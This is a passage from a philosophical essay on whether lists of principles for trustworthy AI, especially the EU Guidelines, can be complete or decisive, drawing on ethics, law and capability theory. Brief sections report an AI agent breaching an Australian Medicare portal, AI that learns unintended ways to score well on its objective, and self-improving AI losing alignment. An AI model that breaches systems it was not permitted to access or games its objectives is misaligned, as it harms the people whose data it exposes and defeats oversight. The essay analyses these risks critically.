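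None of this stops the killing, because the three principles concern how the system selects people and the paper never applies them to the purpose of the selection. Near the end, Keyes and colleagues attribute this objection to imagined critics, who complain that the audit ignores whether "murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

Two of the three authors returned to the joke seven years later. In *Slurry-as-a-Service*, Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) apply it to pluralistic alignment, research on making AI models reflect the different values of different communities. Their invented company collects data on 32 communities. It measures its success by how closely the share of each group that it kills matches the share that the community prefers, and in the three communities for which the paper gives figures, the two differ by at most four percentage points. The company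 has added respect for diverse values to its principles, but its system is just as deadly. In a footnote, the authors drop the satire to explain that they do not consider all alignment work evil. They argue that if treating values as a technical problem allows systems to do harm, that framing may not be enough.

A parody cannot show how often real companies behave like this, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a fair, accountable and transparent system is always acceptable. It is less obvious whether the same counterexample refutes longer lists.

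The satire of the mulching machine succeeds against a list of three entries but fails against the EU Guidelines, because several of their seven requirements would rule the machine out. Under human agency and oversight, developers should assess the effects on fundamental rights before they build a system that could endanger those rights, and a system that kills people against their will could hardly pass. Technical robustness and safety includes preventing unacceptable harm, and under societal and environmental well-being, AI should benefit all human beings. The lawful component of the Guidelines also excludes murder, and the expert group regarded human dignity as absolute.

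However, only the broad entries, those on rights and well-being, rule out the machine. The company could produce good evidence of accuracy, security, traceability and data quality, and could make its appeal form work with a screen reader. The broad entries rule the machine out because almost everyone already agrees that killing people for food violates them, so they are less reliable where people disagree.

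A hypothetical lender stays within the law but earns most of its profit from late fees. It builds a model to find customers who will often pay late but eventually pay. The model is accurate and secure, and it treats women and men alike. A loan officer supervises it, and customers can get an explanation and complain. Whether it meets the well-being requirement depends on what the assessor thinks of the business. One assessor might think it traps poor people, while another might think it helps people whom every other lender turns away. If the lending is in fact exploitative, an assessor using the list will find a violation only if they recognise the exploitation, and they may well work for the lender.

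Thilo Hagendorff, who conducted one of the surveys of published lists, makes a similar criticism of the whole field. Even if an AI system is fair, explainable, robust, accountable and protective of privacy, its owner can use it to foster social oppression, worsen environmental damage or support an unethical business. Hagendorff blames the habit of treating a system as an isolated technical object that experts can repair. For example, researchers often insist that AI used in criminal prosecution must be explainable, which assumes that explainability is enough to justify using it there.

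The properties Hagendorff names do not include societal well-being, so the criticism applies most directly to shorter lists. An assessor who used the EU Guidelines properly would have to consider both oppression and environmental damage. The criticism still applies to the EU Guidelines in cases like the lender's, where the requirement exists but the people applying it do not see, or do not want to see, that the system violates it.

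### Can AI be trustworthy at all?

Some critics think no list of a system's properties could be sufficient, because trustworthiness is not a property machines can have. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who helped draft the red lines, calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in the article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In his view, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

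*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the full argument. Someone who trusts another person to do something, such as keep a secret, is confident that the person will do it, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they do not. Passengers who rely on a self-driving car can meet all three conditions. But trust usually involves two more. The person trusted can betray the one who trusts them, for example by breaking a promise, and is expected to act from a certain motive. That motive is goodwill on the affective account of trust, and a commitment to do what one ought to do on the normative account.

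A car has no goodwill, and no one can hold it responsible for its actions, so Ryan concludes that it meets neither account. It does meet a third, the rational account, which defines trust as a prediction that someone will perform, whatever their motive. Ryan argues that this is only reliance, which people can place on any dependable object. The difference matters in practice because calling the machine trustworthy can shift responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, also denies that using the AI behind Netflix or Google Maps without knowing how it works amounts to trusting it. Al argues that trust has a function between people that is missing between people and machines.

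One reply is to accept that machines can only be reliable and to look for trustworthiness in the people around them. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust", in which users rely on the technology and trust its supplier. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, likewise holds that trustworthy AI requires reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions. The EU expert group partly anticipated this reply, since it wanted both the technology and everyone involved in a system to be trustworthy.

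If this reply is right, a sufficient list must include conditions on the owner. Some of the seven requirements include such conditions, especially accountability, but none directly covers whether the organisation is honest or what it wants the system for. This matters because, as Metzinger points out in his article, an unethical government or company with good, robust AI can do more damage than one whose systems keep breaking down. Meeting the technical robustness requirement can therefore make things worse when the owner's aims are bad.

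Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue by contrast that machines themselves can be trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. A machine has obligations, in a thin sense, because it has a function. A heart should pump blood because that is its function, and likewise a car's navigation system should find an accurate route when it is installed and working normally. An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to perform its function in the way its designers intended.

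Kelp and Simion answer the argument from betrayal with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague who brings spare sandwiches to work every day gives others good reason to expect more, but no right to feel betrayed if one day there are none, because betrayal requires breaking a norm and the colleague hasn't broken one. Since functions create norms for machines, Kelp and Simion see nothing absurd in saying that an AI system could betray its users. They also point out that people commonly speak of trusting a well-maintained car, and that AI already diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors do, so patients' health may suffer if they refuse to trust it.

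Two other philosophers, J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup, object to this account because a function can be harmful. Carter gives the example of YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it could do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and the account would seem to make it perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that the system would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching, and that this is the correct result. By the same reasoning, the mulching machine is trustworthy at mulching. The reply is consistent, but the EU expert group was trying to secure much more than this kind of trustworthiness. Nyrup prefers to derive a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. A recommender that does the work of a newspaper editor might then have some of an editor's duties, and would fail in them if it spread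 falsehoods. Someone would still have to work out the proper norms for each practice, so a list that suited newspapers might not suit banks.

Kelp and Simion also have a good objection to Song. A network can treat a group of people unjustly even when everyone in the network acts with goodwill and every machine in it is reliable, as happens with systemic racism. So adding conditions on the owner's character does not guarantee that the list is sufficient either.

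The disagreement over "trust" is partly about wording, and practitioners could avoid it by asking whether a system is fit to rely on, though they would still need to know for what purpose. Duenser and Douglas note that people trust a system to do something in particular. A doctor may trust a program's medical advice and have no reason to trust its legal advice. Their review of 172 papers found that authors often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, and they cite Reinhardt's complaint that trust has become an umbrella term for "an inconclusive list of things deemed 'good'". If "trustworthy" means nothing more definite than that, nobody can say when a list of its conditions is complete.

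A claim of sufficiency also has to specify the version of the system. AlgorithmWatch asked in its comment whether an AI system is still the same system after its makers retrain it, even if they changed only one item in the training data, and whether people should then reconsider their trust in it. If the bank's model meets every requirement in March and the team retrains it in April, the March assessment is evidence about a model the bank no longer uses.

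## Are there reasons of principle why no list could be exhaustive?

A list that says only "do what is right" leaves nothing out, so nobody can show that every list must be incomplete. Philosophers who doubt that a list of moral considerations could be exhaustive mean a more useful list, with entries specific enough to tell people something they did not already know. Their main arguments come from moral philosophy, medical ethics, law and development economics, and all predate the EU Guidelines. These arguments give only limited reason to think that full coverage is impossible, but much stronger reason to think that no usable list can be decisive.

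### Ross's unfinished list

Early in the twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that an act is right if it produces more good than any other act open to the person. W. D. Ross replied with an example in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else who was promised nothing. On Moore's principle, it would be right to break the promise. Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify this, so a promise must count for something apart from the good that comes of keeping it.

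Ross therefore replaced Moore's single duty with several.

- Fidelity: keeping promises, including implicit ones, such as the undertaking not to lie that people give by entering into a conversation.
- Reparation: making up for wrongs one has done.
- Gratitude: returning services that others have done.
- Justice: seeing that people's happiness matches what they deserve.
- Beneficence: making other people better off.
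- Self-improvement: improving one's own character or understanding.
- Non-maleficence: not injuring others.

He called these prima facie duties. Keeping a promise, for example, would be a duty if no other morally significant feature of the act counted against it. Someone who misses a trivial appointment to help accident victims does the right thing, but the promise still counted, and they should make it up to the friend they left waiting.

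Ross offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality", and his method explains why. He thought about cases in which he was sure he had a duty, and asked what made him sure. In one case it was a promise, in another a wrong he had done, and he could not reduce either reason to the other. He saw no reason to expect every duty to have the same source. Someone using this method can check each entry, but cannot rule out that the next case will require a new one. Ross accepted this limitation, writing that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic".

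Ross was being modest here about what he knew, which leaves open whether such a list could be complete. Later in the same chapter, after rearranging the list somewhat, he wrote that its entries seemed to be "in principle, all the ways" in which prima facie duties arise. He was much firmer that such a list cannot be decisive. When some features of an act count for it and others against it, no principle settles whether the act is right on the whole. Ross compared the decision to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others.

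Critics have called Ross's list an unconnected heap of duties. David McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, sets out their reasoning before answering it. They argue that if the duties have no common source, nothing explains why the list includes gratitude but not, say, patriotism. People who disagree about an entry can only report their intuitions, and without a test for what belongs on the list, nobody can tell whether it is complete.

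McNaughton replies that Ross's theory does have a structure, because a few basic duties explain many others. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes from three of them: gratitude for what the state has provided, an implicit promise made by living there, and the good that laws do. People can therefore argue for shortening the list by showing that one entry is a case of another or derives from others, and for lengthening it by finding a consideration that no existing entry explains. Ross himself shortened his list to five basic duties when he came to treat self-improvement and justice as ways of producing good. By the same test, patriotism needs no entry of its own if gratitude and implicit promises explain everything that people owe to their country.

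This is a good answer to the charge that the list is arbitrary, but it does less to show that anyone could know the list is complete. We can show that an entry is redundant using only the list, but we can't show that one is missing until somebody thinks of it. McNaughton also compares Ross's duties to Euclid's five axioms, which form a system because together they cover the subject, even though none follows from the others. But the critics question whether Ross's duties do cover all of morality.

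### Chapter headings

The four principles of biomedical ethics, which AI4People adapted for AI, faced a harsher version of this criticism. In 1990, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" for using such principles in place of a moral theory, and they later developed their critique with Charles Culver. Annoni (2026) reconstructs their four-step argument in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*.

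1. A genuine moral principle is shorthand for a whole theory. John Stuart Mill's principle of utility, for example, sums up utilitarianism.
2. When such a principle is unclear, or seems to conflict with something else, people can go back to the theory for an answer.
3. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress took their four principles from several theories that contradict one another. Autonomy is the main theme of Immanuel Kant's ethics, for instance, and justice of John Rawls's.
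4. A doctor who finds one of the four unclear therefore has no theory to go back to. The principles are only chapter headings, which name topics to think about without saying what to think.

The critics concluded that "when guidance is needed", the principles "are of no use".

A dispute in medical ethics illustrates this complaint. Thomas Percival, a British physician whose 1803 book was the model for the American Medical Association's first code of ethics, held that patients lose their right to the truth about their condition if hearing it might kill them. Many later medical ethicists have put more weight on the patient's right to know. A doctor could take either side and still claim to respect both autonomy and beneficence.

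Beauchamp replies that the critics expect principles to do what people must do themselves. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (Beauchamp, 1994), he describes the principles as where the real work begins, and denies that the room they leave for judgement is a defect. This work is largely specification, which means making a general principle more precise by saying what it demands, of whom and in what circumstances. For example, a doctor who also does research owes present patients the best care and future patients new knowledge, and these duties can conflict. A specification could forbid doctors to use their own patients in their research, or allow it if they tell the patients about both roles and any conflict between them. Beauchamp considers a specification acceptable if it fits with the other norms people accept and strengthens the support these norms give one another.

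Clouser, Gert and Culver accepted that people have to refine general principles somehow, but thought this method made matters worse. One hospital could adopt the ban and another the disclosure rule, and each could claim to have specified the principles correctly. Without an impartial standard for choosing between the two rules, people can use the method to justify whatever they have already decided. What "autonomy" required would then vary from place to place, and nobody could know its requirements in general.

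The critics' own system does not settle every case either. It consists of moral rules, such as "do not kill", moral ideals, and a procedure for hard cases. People first describe a case using only facts that anyone could understand. They then ask what would happen if everyone knew that acting in a certain way was allowed in such cases. The act is strongly justified if everyone would favour allowing it, and unjustified if nobody would. If people are divided, the act is controversial, and someone who does it may still be liable to punishment, so the procedure gives no single answer in the cases where people most want one. Annoni adds that the system does not cover the special duties of doctors, because they do not follow from a morality that is the same for everyone.

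The chapter-headings argument counts mainly against decisiveness. It does not count against coverage, since a set of headings can name every topic. It also makes sufficiency hard to establish, because nobody can say that a hospital has met the principle of autonomy until someone has decided what autonomy requires there. Beauchamp concedes most of this, writing that bioethics has no "canonical content" and that even detailed rules will need further specification when new circumstances arise.

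### Features that change sides

Ross and Beauchamp both assumed that each entry on a list either always counts for an act or always counts against it. For Ross, the fact that an act would keep a promise always counts in its favour. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy disagrees. He holds that a feature can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Philosophers call this view moral particularism.

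In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy gives the example of someone who borrows a book from a friend and then discovers that the friend stole it from a library. Normally, borrowing a book from someone is a reason to give it back to them. On Ross's account, that reason would still exist here, though a stronger reason to return the book to the library would outweigh it. Dancy thinks there is no reason at all to return the book to the friend.

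Ross wanted principles on which a feature always counts for an act or always counts against it. If Dancy is right that the same feature can do either, depending on the circumstances, such principles are false, and a longer list would only contain more false principles. Adding exceptions would help if there were a limited number of them, but Dancy sees no reason why the circumstances that can change how a feature counts should ever run out. He therefore concludes that no finite set of principles captures morality.

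Generalists, the philosophers who defend principles, have several replies. One is that the features that count differently in different cases are not the basic ones. McNaughton discusses the card game Cheat, in which players have to lie, so the fact that a statement is a lie does not count against making it. The example is consistent with Ross's list, although it seems to support Dancy, because the list includes no separate duty not to lie. On Ross's account, lying is usually wrong because it breaks an implicit promise to tell the truth and harms someone. A player of Cheat does neither, so the basic duties explain why lying is wrong elsewhere but not in the game. The stolen book may have a similar explanation, because a borrower's basic duty is to respect the owner's rights, and the friend is not the owner.

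This reply is less convincing for features that already seem basic. A torturer's pleasure in the victim's pain does not seem to count in favour of torture, and most people think it makes the torture worse. Generalists can answer by writing the exception into the principle, as Ross did when he held that pleasure is good unless it is undeserved or expresses a bad disposition. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend this strategy in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They point out that a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts, so principles are not ruled out just because a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

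Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that such exceptions must come to an end. People learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and largely agree with one another. It would be hard to explain how anyone could learn this if right acts had no pattern in common. The argument is strong, but it shows only that some pattern exists. People also learn to recognise faces and funny remarks, and nobody has written down complete rules for either. Even if generalists are right that a finite set of true principles exists, it may be too long or complicated for anyone to state. A committee drafting a list would then be no better off than if Dancy were right.

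Dancy's argument is less of a problem for a list of topics. He accepts that a principle can remind people how important a feature may be in suitable circumstances, and a list of such reminders could cover a lot. The argument is a bigger problem for sufficiency, because satisfying a principle on the list could make things worse, as Metzinger said of robust AI in the hands of an unethical owner. It is also a problem for decisiveness, because someone has to judge in each case which way a feature counts.

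### Cases that nobody foresaw

A rule can also fail when a case arises that its writers never imagined. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly bans ordinary cars, but it is much less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that every general term has a core of settled meaning and an unsettled edge, a property he called open texture.

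Better drafting can reduce the number of unclear cases but cannot eliminate them, and Hart gave two reasons. First, people who write rules do not know every combination of circumstances that the future will bring. They could provide for every case in advance if the world had a limited number of features and they knew all the ways these could combine, but it does not. Second, and partly for this reason, their aims are unsettled. The council that banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet and was thinking of cars. It had not decided whether to give up some of that quiet for the pleasure of children with electric toys, because the question had not come up. When it does, someone has to make a choice that the rule does not settle.

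The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in 1958 that people understand a rule by its purpose, not word by word. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is undoubtedly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. A purpose can therefore guide people in cases that the words do not fit. This is an advantage of stating aims as well as rules, as the EU Guidelines do with their principles and requirements. Fuller's reply does not fully answer Hart, though, because a purpose can be unsettled too. People could know that the council wanted the park to be pleasant and still not know whether the toy cars should stay.

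Hart still considered rules useful, and he thought that most cases fall within their core. He noted that when legislators cannot foresee the details, they often use broad standards instead, such as "reasonable" care, and leave courts to work out what these require. Such standards still apply as the world changes, but only because they leave the decision until later. Open texture can therefore make specific rules go out of date, and it can leave both specific rules and broad standards unable to settle a case.

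The EU Guidelines similarly say that an ethics code for a particular field, however detailed future versions may be, "can never function as a substitute for ethical reasoning itself", because such reasoning has to stay sensitive to details of context that general guidelines cannot capture. This claim is stronger than the statement that the seven requirements are non-exhaustive, because an incomplete list might one day be completed, whereas no amount of added detail would remove the need to think about the case at hand. The Guidelines do not set out an argument for the claim, but Hart's account of unforeseen cases and Dancy's account of reasons would both support it.

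### An open list or no fixed list

If a list will always need revision, its writers can publish one and keep it open to change, or decline to settle on one at all. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen have argued over this choice. Both think a society should be assessed by people's capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and to be, but they disagree about whether a theorist should say which capabilities matter most.

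Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She calls the list open-ended and has revised it several times. She also keeps the entries general so that each country can work out the details. A right to free speech that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive for the United States. She holds that a society must guarantee all ten at an adequate level to be fully just, but she describes the list as only a partial account of justice.

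Nussbaum argues for a list mainly because the alternative is too vague. Sen often writes about freedom as a general good, but freedoms conflict, and they are not equally valuable. The freedom of businesses to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. The freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is trivial, and the freedom to rape one's wife without punishment is an injustice in itself. A theory that simply endorsed freedom would be "hopelessly vague", because nobody could use it to tell whether a society was just. A list also gives critics a standard for judging a government whose own public sees nothing wrong. Nussbaum wants to be able to say that girls have a right to equal education even in a country where most people disagree.

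Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, accepts lists made for a particular purpose. He helped develop the United Nations' Human Development Index, which is based on a very short list of capabilities that experts could calculate from available statistics. But he opposes a "cemented" list that is supposed to be complete and final. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it zero weight in every exercise, regardless of the exercise's purpose or the social conditions. He gives three reasons why this would be a mistake.

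People need lists for different purposes. Someone measuring poverty may need different entries from someone defining basic human rights. Social conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made that ability important to all Indians. Finally, people come to understand things better through public discussion, even when conditions stay the same. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to the freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had recognised only vaguely or not at all.

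In the example of India, a list that was adequate in 1947 later became inadequate. The feminist example is different because that freedom mattered before the economists pointed it out, so a list without it was already incomplete. Sen also doubts that any list could be decisive, because whether nutrition or shelter should come first depends on whether people in a particular place are hungry or homeless.

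Sen's criticism of cemented lists does not apply to Nussbaum's, which she expects to change, and he calls her list extremely useful for its practical purpose. They still disagree about whether a list can have authority before the public has discussed and accepted it. Nussbaum's list gives people a standard they can use at once, including against majorities, but one philosopher has chosen the entries, and anything she has overlooked does not count until somebody persuades her to add it. Sen's procedure can respond to new technology and new ideas, and it gives the people concerned a say. However, it provides no agreed standard until they have had their discussion, which may go badly where some people, often women, have little power to take part.

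Sen's procedure also relies on at least one fixed commitment. Jansson (2016) points out in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about whether it is. Anyone who leaves the whole list to public reasoning has therefore already put deliberation on it.

Nussbaum's open list seems the better model for people who write principles, provided they also adopt Sen's practice of saying what the list is for and inviting the public to change it. Engineers and officials need a list they can use before that public discussion has taken place. But an open list is useful only if someone is assigned to revise it on a set date.

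### The case for a complete list

The most ambitious way to make a list exhaustive is to replace it with a single principle from which everything else follows, such as Moore's principle that an act is right if it produces the most good. This principle applies to every act, including those involving machines not yet invented, so if it is true, it has full coverage and is perfectly durable. It is also decisive in theory, because one option always produces the most good unless there is a tie.

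Ross attacked both the truth and the usefulness of this principle. If a promise counts for something apart from its consequences, as the example of the 1,001 units suggests, the principle omits a moral consideration and so is not exhaustive. It is also hard to apply. Someone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure needs to know which is the greater good, and Ross thought Moore could offer only an opinion on this, no better founded than an opinion about which of two duties is more urgent. The effects of an act are also too many and too varied for anyone to add up.

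Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) offers a master principle that is less vulnerable to Ross's example. On this principle, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted them. Those rules would surely include one about keeping promises, because people benefit from being able to rely on each other. The theory also answers the complaint about an unconnected heap, since it tests whether a rule belongs on the list by whether adding it would make the whole code work better. And it explains why the list should change, because different rules may work best in different conditions.

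This is probably the strongest case for completeness, but it shows that the test is complete, not any list that people could write today. Applying the test would require predicting how rival codes would affect a whole society, and people would disagree about that as much as they disagree about ethics. Hooker also accepts that a code must be simple enough for people to learn, which limits how many situations its rules can address. To guard against terrible results in the remaining cases, he includes a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even when this means breaking the other rules.

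That rule resembles an easier way to complete a list, which is to add a residual entry such as "any other serious harm". If someone objects that the list omits a particular harm, its defenders can reply that the last entry includes it. Such an entry requires no theory of what the harms have in common, so it would work on a list like Ross's.

A catch-all entry makes a list exhaustive only if its wording is broad enough. "Any other serious harm" does not cover small harms to very large numbers of people, or wrongs that harm nobody, such as breaking a promise to someone who has died. Widening the entry to "any other morally relevant consideration" would make the list exhaustive and durable, but the entry would then be no more helpful than "do what is right".

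Courts do not always read residual entries as broadly as the words allow. A 1919 US law made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. It defined motor vehicles as cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A man was convicted under this law for transporting a stolen aeroplane, which is self-propelled and does not run on rails. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the examples and the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" suggested something that moves on land. The residual entry therefore did not cover aeroplanes, although such entries exist to cover unlisted cases and aeroplanes were already well known in 1919.

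The court had good reason to be cautious, because people should be able to tell in advance what they can be punished for. When an ethics list carries no penalties, its residual entry can be read more broadly. The entry then gives a team a reason to look for harms the list doesn't name, and the team can't excuse a harm by saying it wasn't listed.

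## What have the lists left out, and what does an omission cost?

Most published lists of principles for trustworthy AI omit the people who label training data, the animals that AI affects, and much of the technology's environmental harm. Thilo Hagendorff, who had earlier surveyed 22 of the lists, described these three gaps in 2022. Truthfulness, intellectual property and children's rights get more attention but are still marginal. Corrêa and colleagues found all three among the 200 documents they surveyed, but none is a heading in the EU, OECD, UNESCO or NIST list. Only six of the survey's 17 principles appear in more than half of the documents.

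### The hidden costs of a model

Much of AI depends on manual work. A system that recognises pedestrians, for example, learns from photographs in which someone has marked each pedestrian. Other workers transcribe recordings, rate search results or screen out abusive material. According to Hagendorff, companies buy this "click work" wherever it is cheapest, and the workers typically have no minimum-wage protection. Many do not know what their labels are for and may be helping to build military AI. *Blind Spots in AI Ethics and Biases in AI governance* (Corrêa, 2020) puts typical pay at less than two dollars an hour and adds that some companies charge the workers a commission on each transaction. Writers on AI ethics have worried far more about the taxi and truck drivers whom AI may replace than about these workers.

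AI involves animals in two ways. Some neuroscientists operate on the brains of living animals to design neural networks that work more like brains, and one project set out to map every connection in a cubic millimetre of rat brain. Farmers also use AI to track pigs with cameras and to analyse the sounds poultry make for early signs of disease. Hagendorff found almost no discussion of either practice in AI ethics, although animal ethicists have debated experiments and farming for decades.

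Electricity use is only part of AI's environmental harm. Hagendorff cites an early estimate that developing a large model can emit about 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and also describes the mines, smelters, cooling systems and toxic electronic waste along the supply chain. Corrêa notes that mining coltan, an ore used in electronic components, has involved child labour. Corrêa also reports that, of the 22 documents in Hagendorff's survey, nine mentioned labour rights and unemployment caused by technology, eight mentioned AI weapons, and only two mentioned inputs such as energy, natural resources and click work.

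### Why these subjects?

Hagendorff's main explanation is that the writers of lists favour problems with a technical fix. Engineers can protect privacy by adding random noise to data, explain a model by building a simpler version of it, and improve safety by paying people to attack the system. They have no similar technique for helping an underpaid worker in another country. Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in the documents from 2014, but it was the dominant one by 2018. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that it rose because researchers already had methods for interpreting models, and had little idea how to approach truthfulness or labour rights.

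This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Few of the early lists mentioned sustainability, even though energy use is easier to measure than fairness and engineers know how to reduce it by training smaller models. Most lists include accountability, although no software can provide it.

Hagendorff's second explanation better fits the omission of energy. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders, such as factory smoke, a negative externality. AI harms miners, data workers, animals and future generations, but they seldom write the lists or buy the products. Children do use the products, but they do not sit on expert groups either.

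### Which gaps have later lists filled?

Of the topics missing from earlier lists, the environment has gained the most coverage. It entered the EU requirements in 2019, and the OECD made it explicit in 2024. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* includes a question about whether a team has ways to evaluate its system's energy use and carbon emissions. Truthfulness has also gained some coverage, because the OECD's 2024 revision addresses misinformation that AI amplifies. ALTAI has no heading for children's rights, but the expert group recommends a separate assessment of fundamental rights before a team uses ALTAI, and one of its suggested questions for that assessment is whether the team tests for harm to children.

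Other gaps remain largely open. ALTAI has a set of questions on work, but they concern the workplace that adopts the system. They would prompt the bank to consult its loan officers about a new model, but not to ask what a supplier paid the people who labelled the data. The introduction to the well-being requirement lists "other sentient beings" among the stakeholders, but none of the questions under it mentions animals. In the passage on audits, the expert group notes that companies need not always disclose their intellectual property, but ALTAI has no question about whether a developer had the right to use other people's work as training data.

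At least one omission concerns a problem that some of the drafters evidently knew about. In a footnote to its 2018 draft, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that the minerals in the batteries of AI devices most often come from uncertified mines and contribute to "the inhumane treatment of individuals". The group did not turn this problem into a question for practitioners.

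### The concern that became a footnote

The draft's section on long-term risks moved from the main text into a footnote. In 2018 the group had warned about an AI system that builds a more powerful successor, which then does the same. Such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing guarantees that its goals survive each round of changes. The group also warned that artificial consciousness could lead to large amounts of suffering and to machines that might have rights. It noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan already aimed to build conscious machines, and it recommended investment in understanding such risks.

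The group's caution in 2019, when it confined these examples to a footnote, was typical. Corrêa and colleagues classed about 2% of their 200 documents as concerned mainly with long-term problems. Another 52% combined long-term and present problems, but that category also includes job losses and environmental sustainability, so it is weak evidence of how many writers had considered self-improving AI.

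By late 2026, developers and governments were treating AI that speeds up AI research as a present concern. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. At the end of November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could soon be improving itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026).

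This proves the draft only partly right. The draft described an unsupervised process, whereas METR measured AI that assists human researchers, and neither development bears on the draft's concern about consciousness. But the expert group had identified the general danger almost eight years earlier. Its list didn't get that warning to practitioners because the warning was in a footnote, which gives a team working through the requirements nothing to act on.

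### Three cases from 2026

An entry on a list can cover a problem without leading anyone to look for it beforehand. Three recent cases test whether the EU list, in its 2019 requirements and more detailed 2020 questions, covers the problems that arose and whether it would have led anyone to look for them.

**Companion chatbots and minors.** Character.AI, which offers AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). Human agency and oversight covers this risk, as does prevention of harm. In its assessment questions on human agency, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks directly whether a system simulates social interaction and whether it could create attachment, encourage addiction or manipulate people. If so, the team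 should say what it has done for users who develop "a disproportionate attachment" to the system.

A team that answered its questions honestly would have looked for this problem, so the list passes the test of foresight. It is less helpful on attachment in young users. The questions about children are in the separate assessment of fundamental rights, so a team could consider attachment with adults in mind and treat child protection as a matter of blocking unsuitable content. The questions also don't specify how much attachment is disproportionate for a lonely 14-year-old.

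In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Several requirements cover the incident, including technical robustness and safety, privacy, and accountability.

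Most of the security questions, however, concern attacks on the AI system, such as corrupted training data or inputs designed to fool it. A team could defend its agent against all of these and never ask whether the agent might attack someone else. Two questions do apply, a broad one about whether faults or misuse could make the system cause damage and another about whether there is a way to stop it safely. An imaginative engineer might have inferred the risk of a break-in from these, but would have had to supply most of the foresight.

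The expert group came closest when it asked whether teams had considered that their system might learn "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". Learning such methods could lead an agent to do something its developers never intended. But the question applies only to systems that keep learning while in use, so a team whose agent had finished training could skip it.

**AI that speeds up AI research.** The well-being requirement covers this case because under it AI systems must not threaten society at large. Its questions cover effects beyond a system's users, but the examples concern democracy, such as fake news and divided electorates. A laboratory could truthfully report that its AI research assistant was accurate, secure, well documented and under human supervision, and still contribute to the risk, which comes from the combined effect of many such assistants on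 the pace of the whole field. Assessing one system at a time is badly suited to finding that risk, and the list gives less warning here than in the other two cases.

Defenders of broad headings can point out that all three cases fit the list without amendment, which is a real advantage. The expert group did not need to foresee AI agents for Australian officials to identify which principle this agent had violated, and a developer could not claim that nobody had told it to avoid harm. A detailed code from 2019 would probably not have covered such agents.

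"Prevention of harm" is broad enough to fit almost any accident, so the fact that it fits here shows little about the list. To test foresight fairly, researchers could give a list to teams that know the plans for a product but not what happened later, and count how many name the eventual problem. They would also need control teams with no list, because experienced engineers might spot the problem anyway. The three cases here are a weaker test, since hindsight makes it easy to see which question mattered.

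### When pursuing part of a list makes things worse

When a list omits a principle, we lose the good that principle would have done. The omission can do much more harm if people or machines work hard to satisfy the principles that remain.

Suppose the bank's team has 12 weeks to divide between making the loan model accurate, making it fair, and checking that borrowers can afford the loans it approves. If the team spends *a*, *b* and *c* weeks on these tasks, the value of its work is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the time spent on a task then adds about 0.69, so the first weeks add more value than later ones. The bank's list mentions accuracy and fairness but leaves out affordability.

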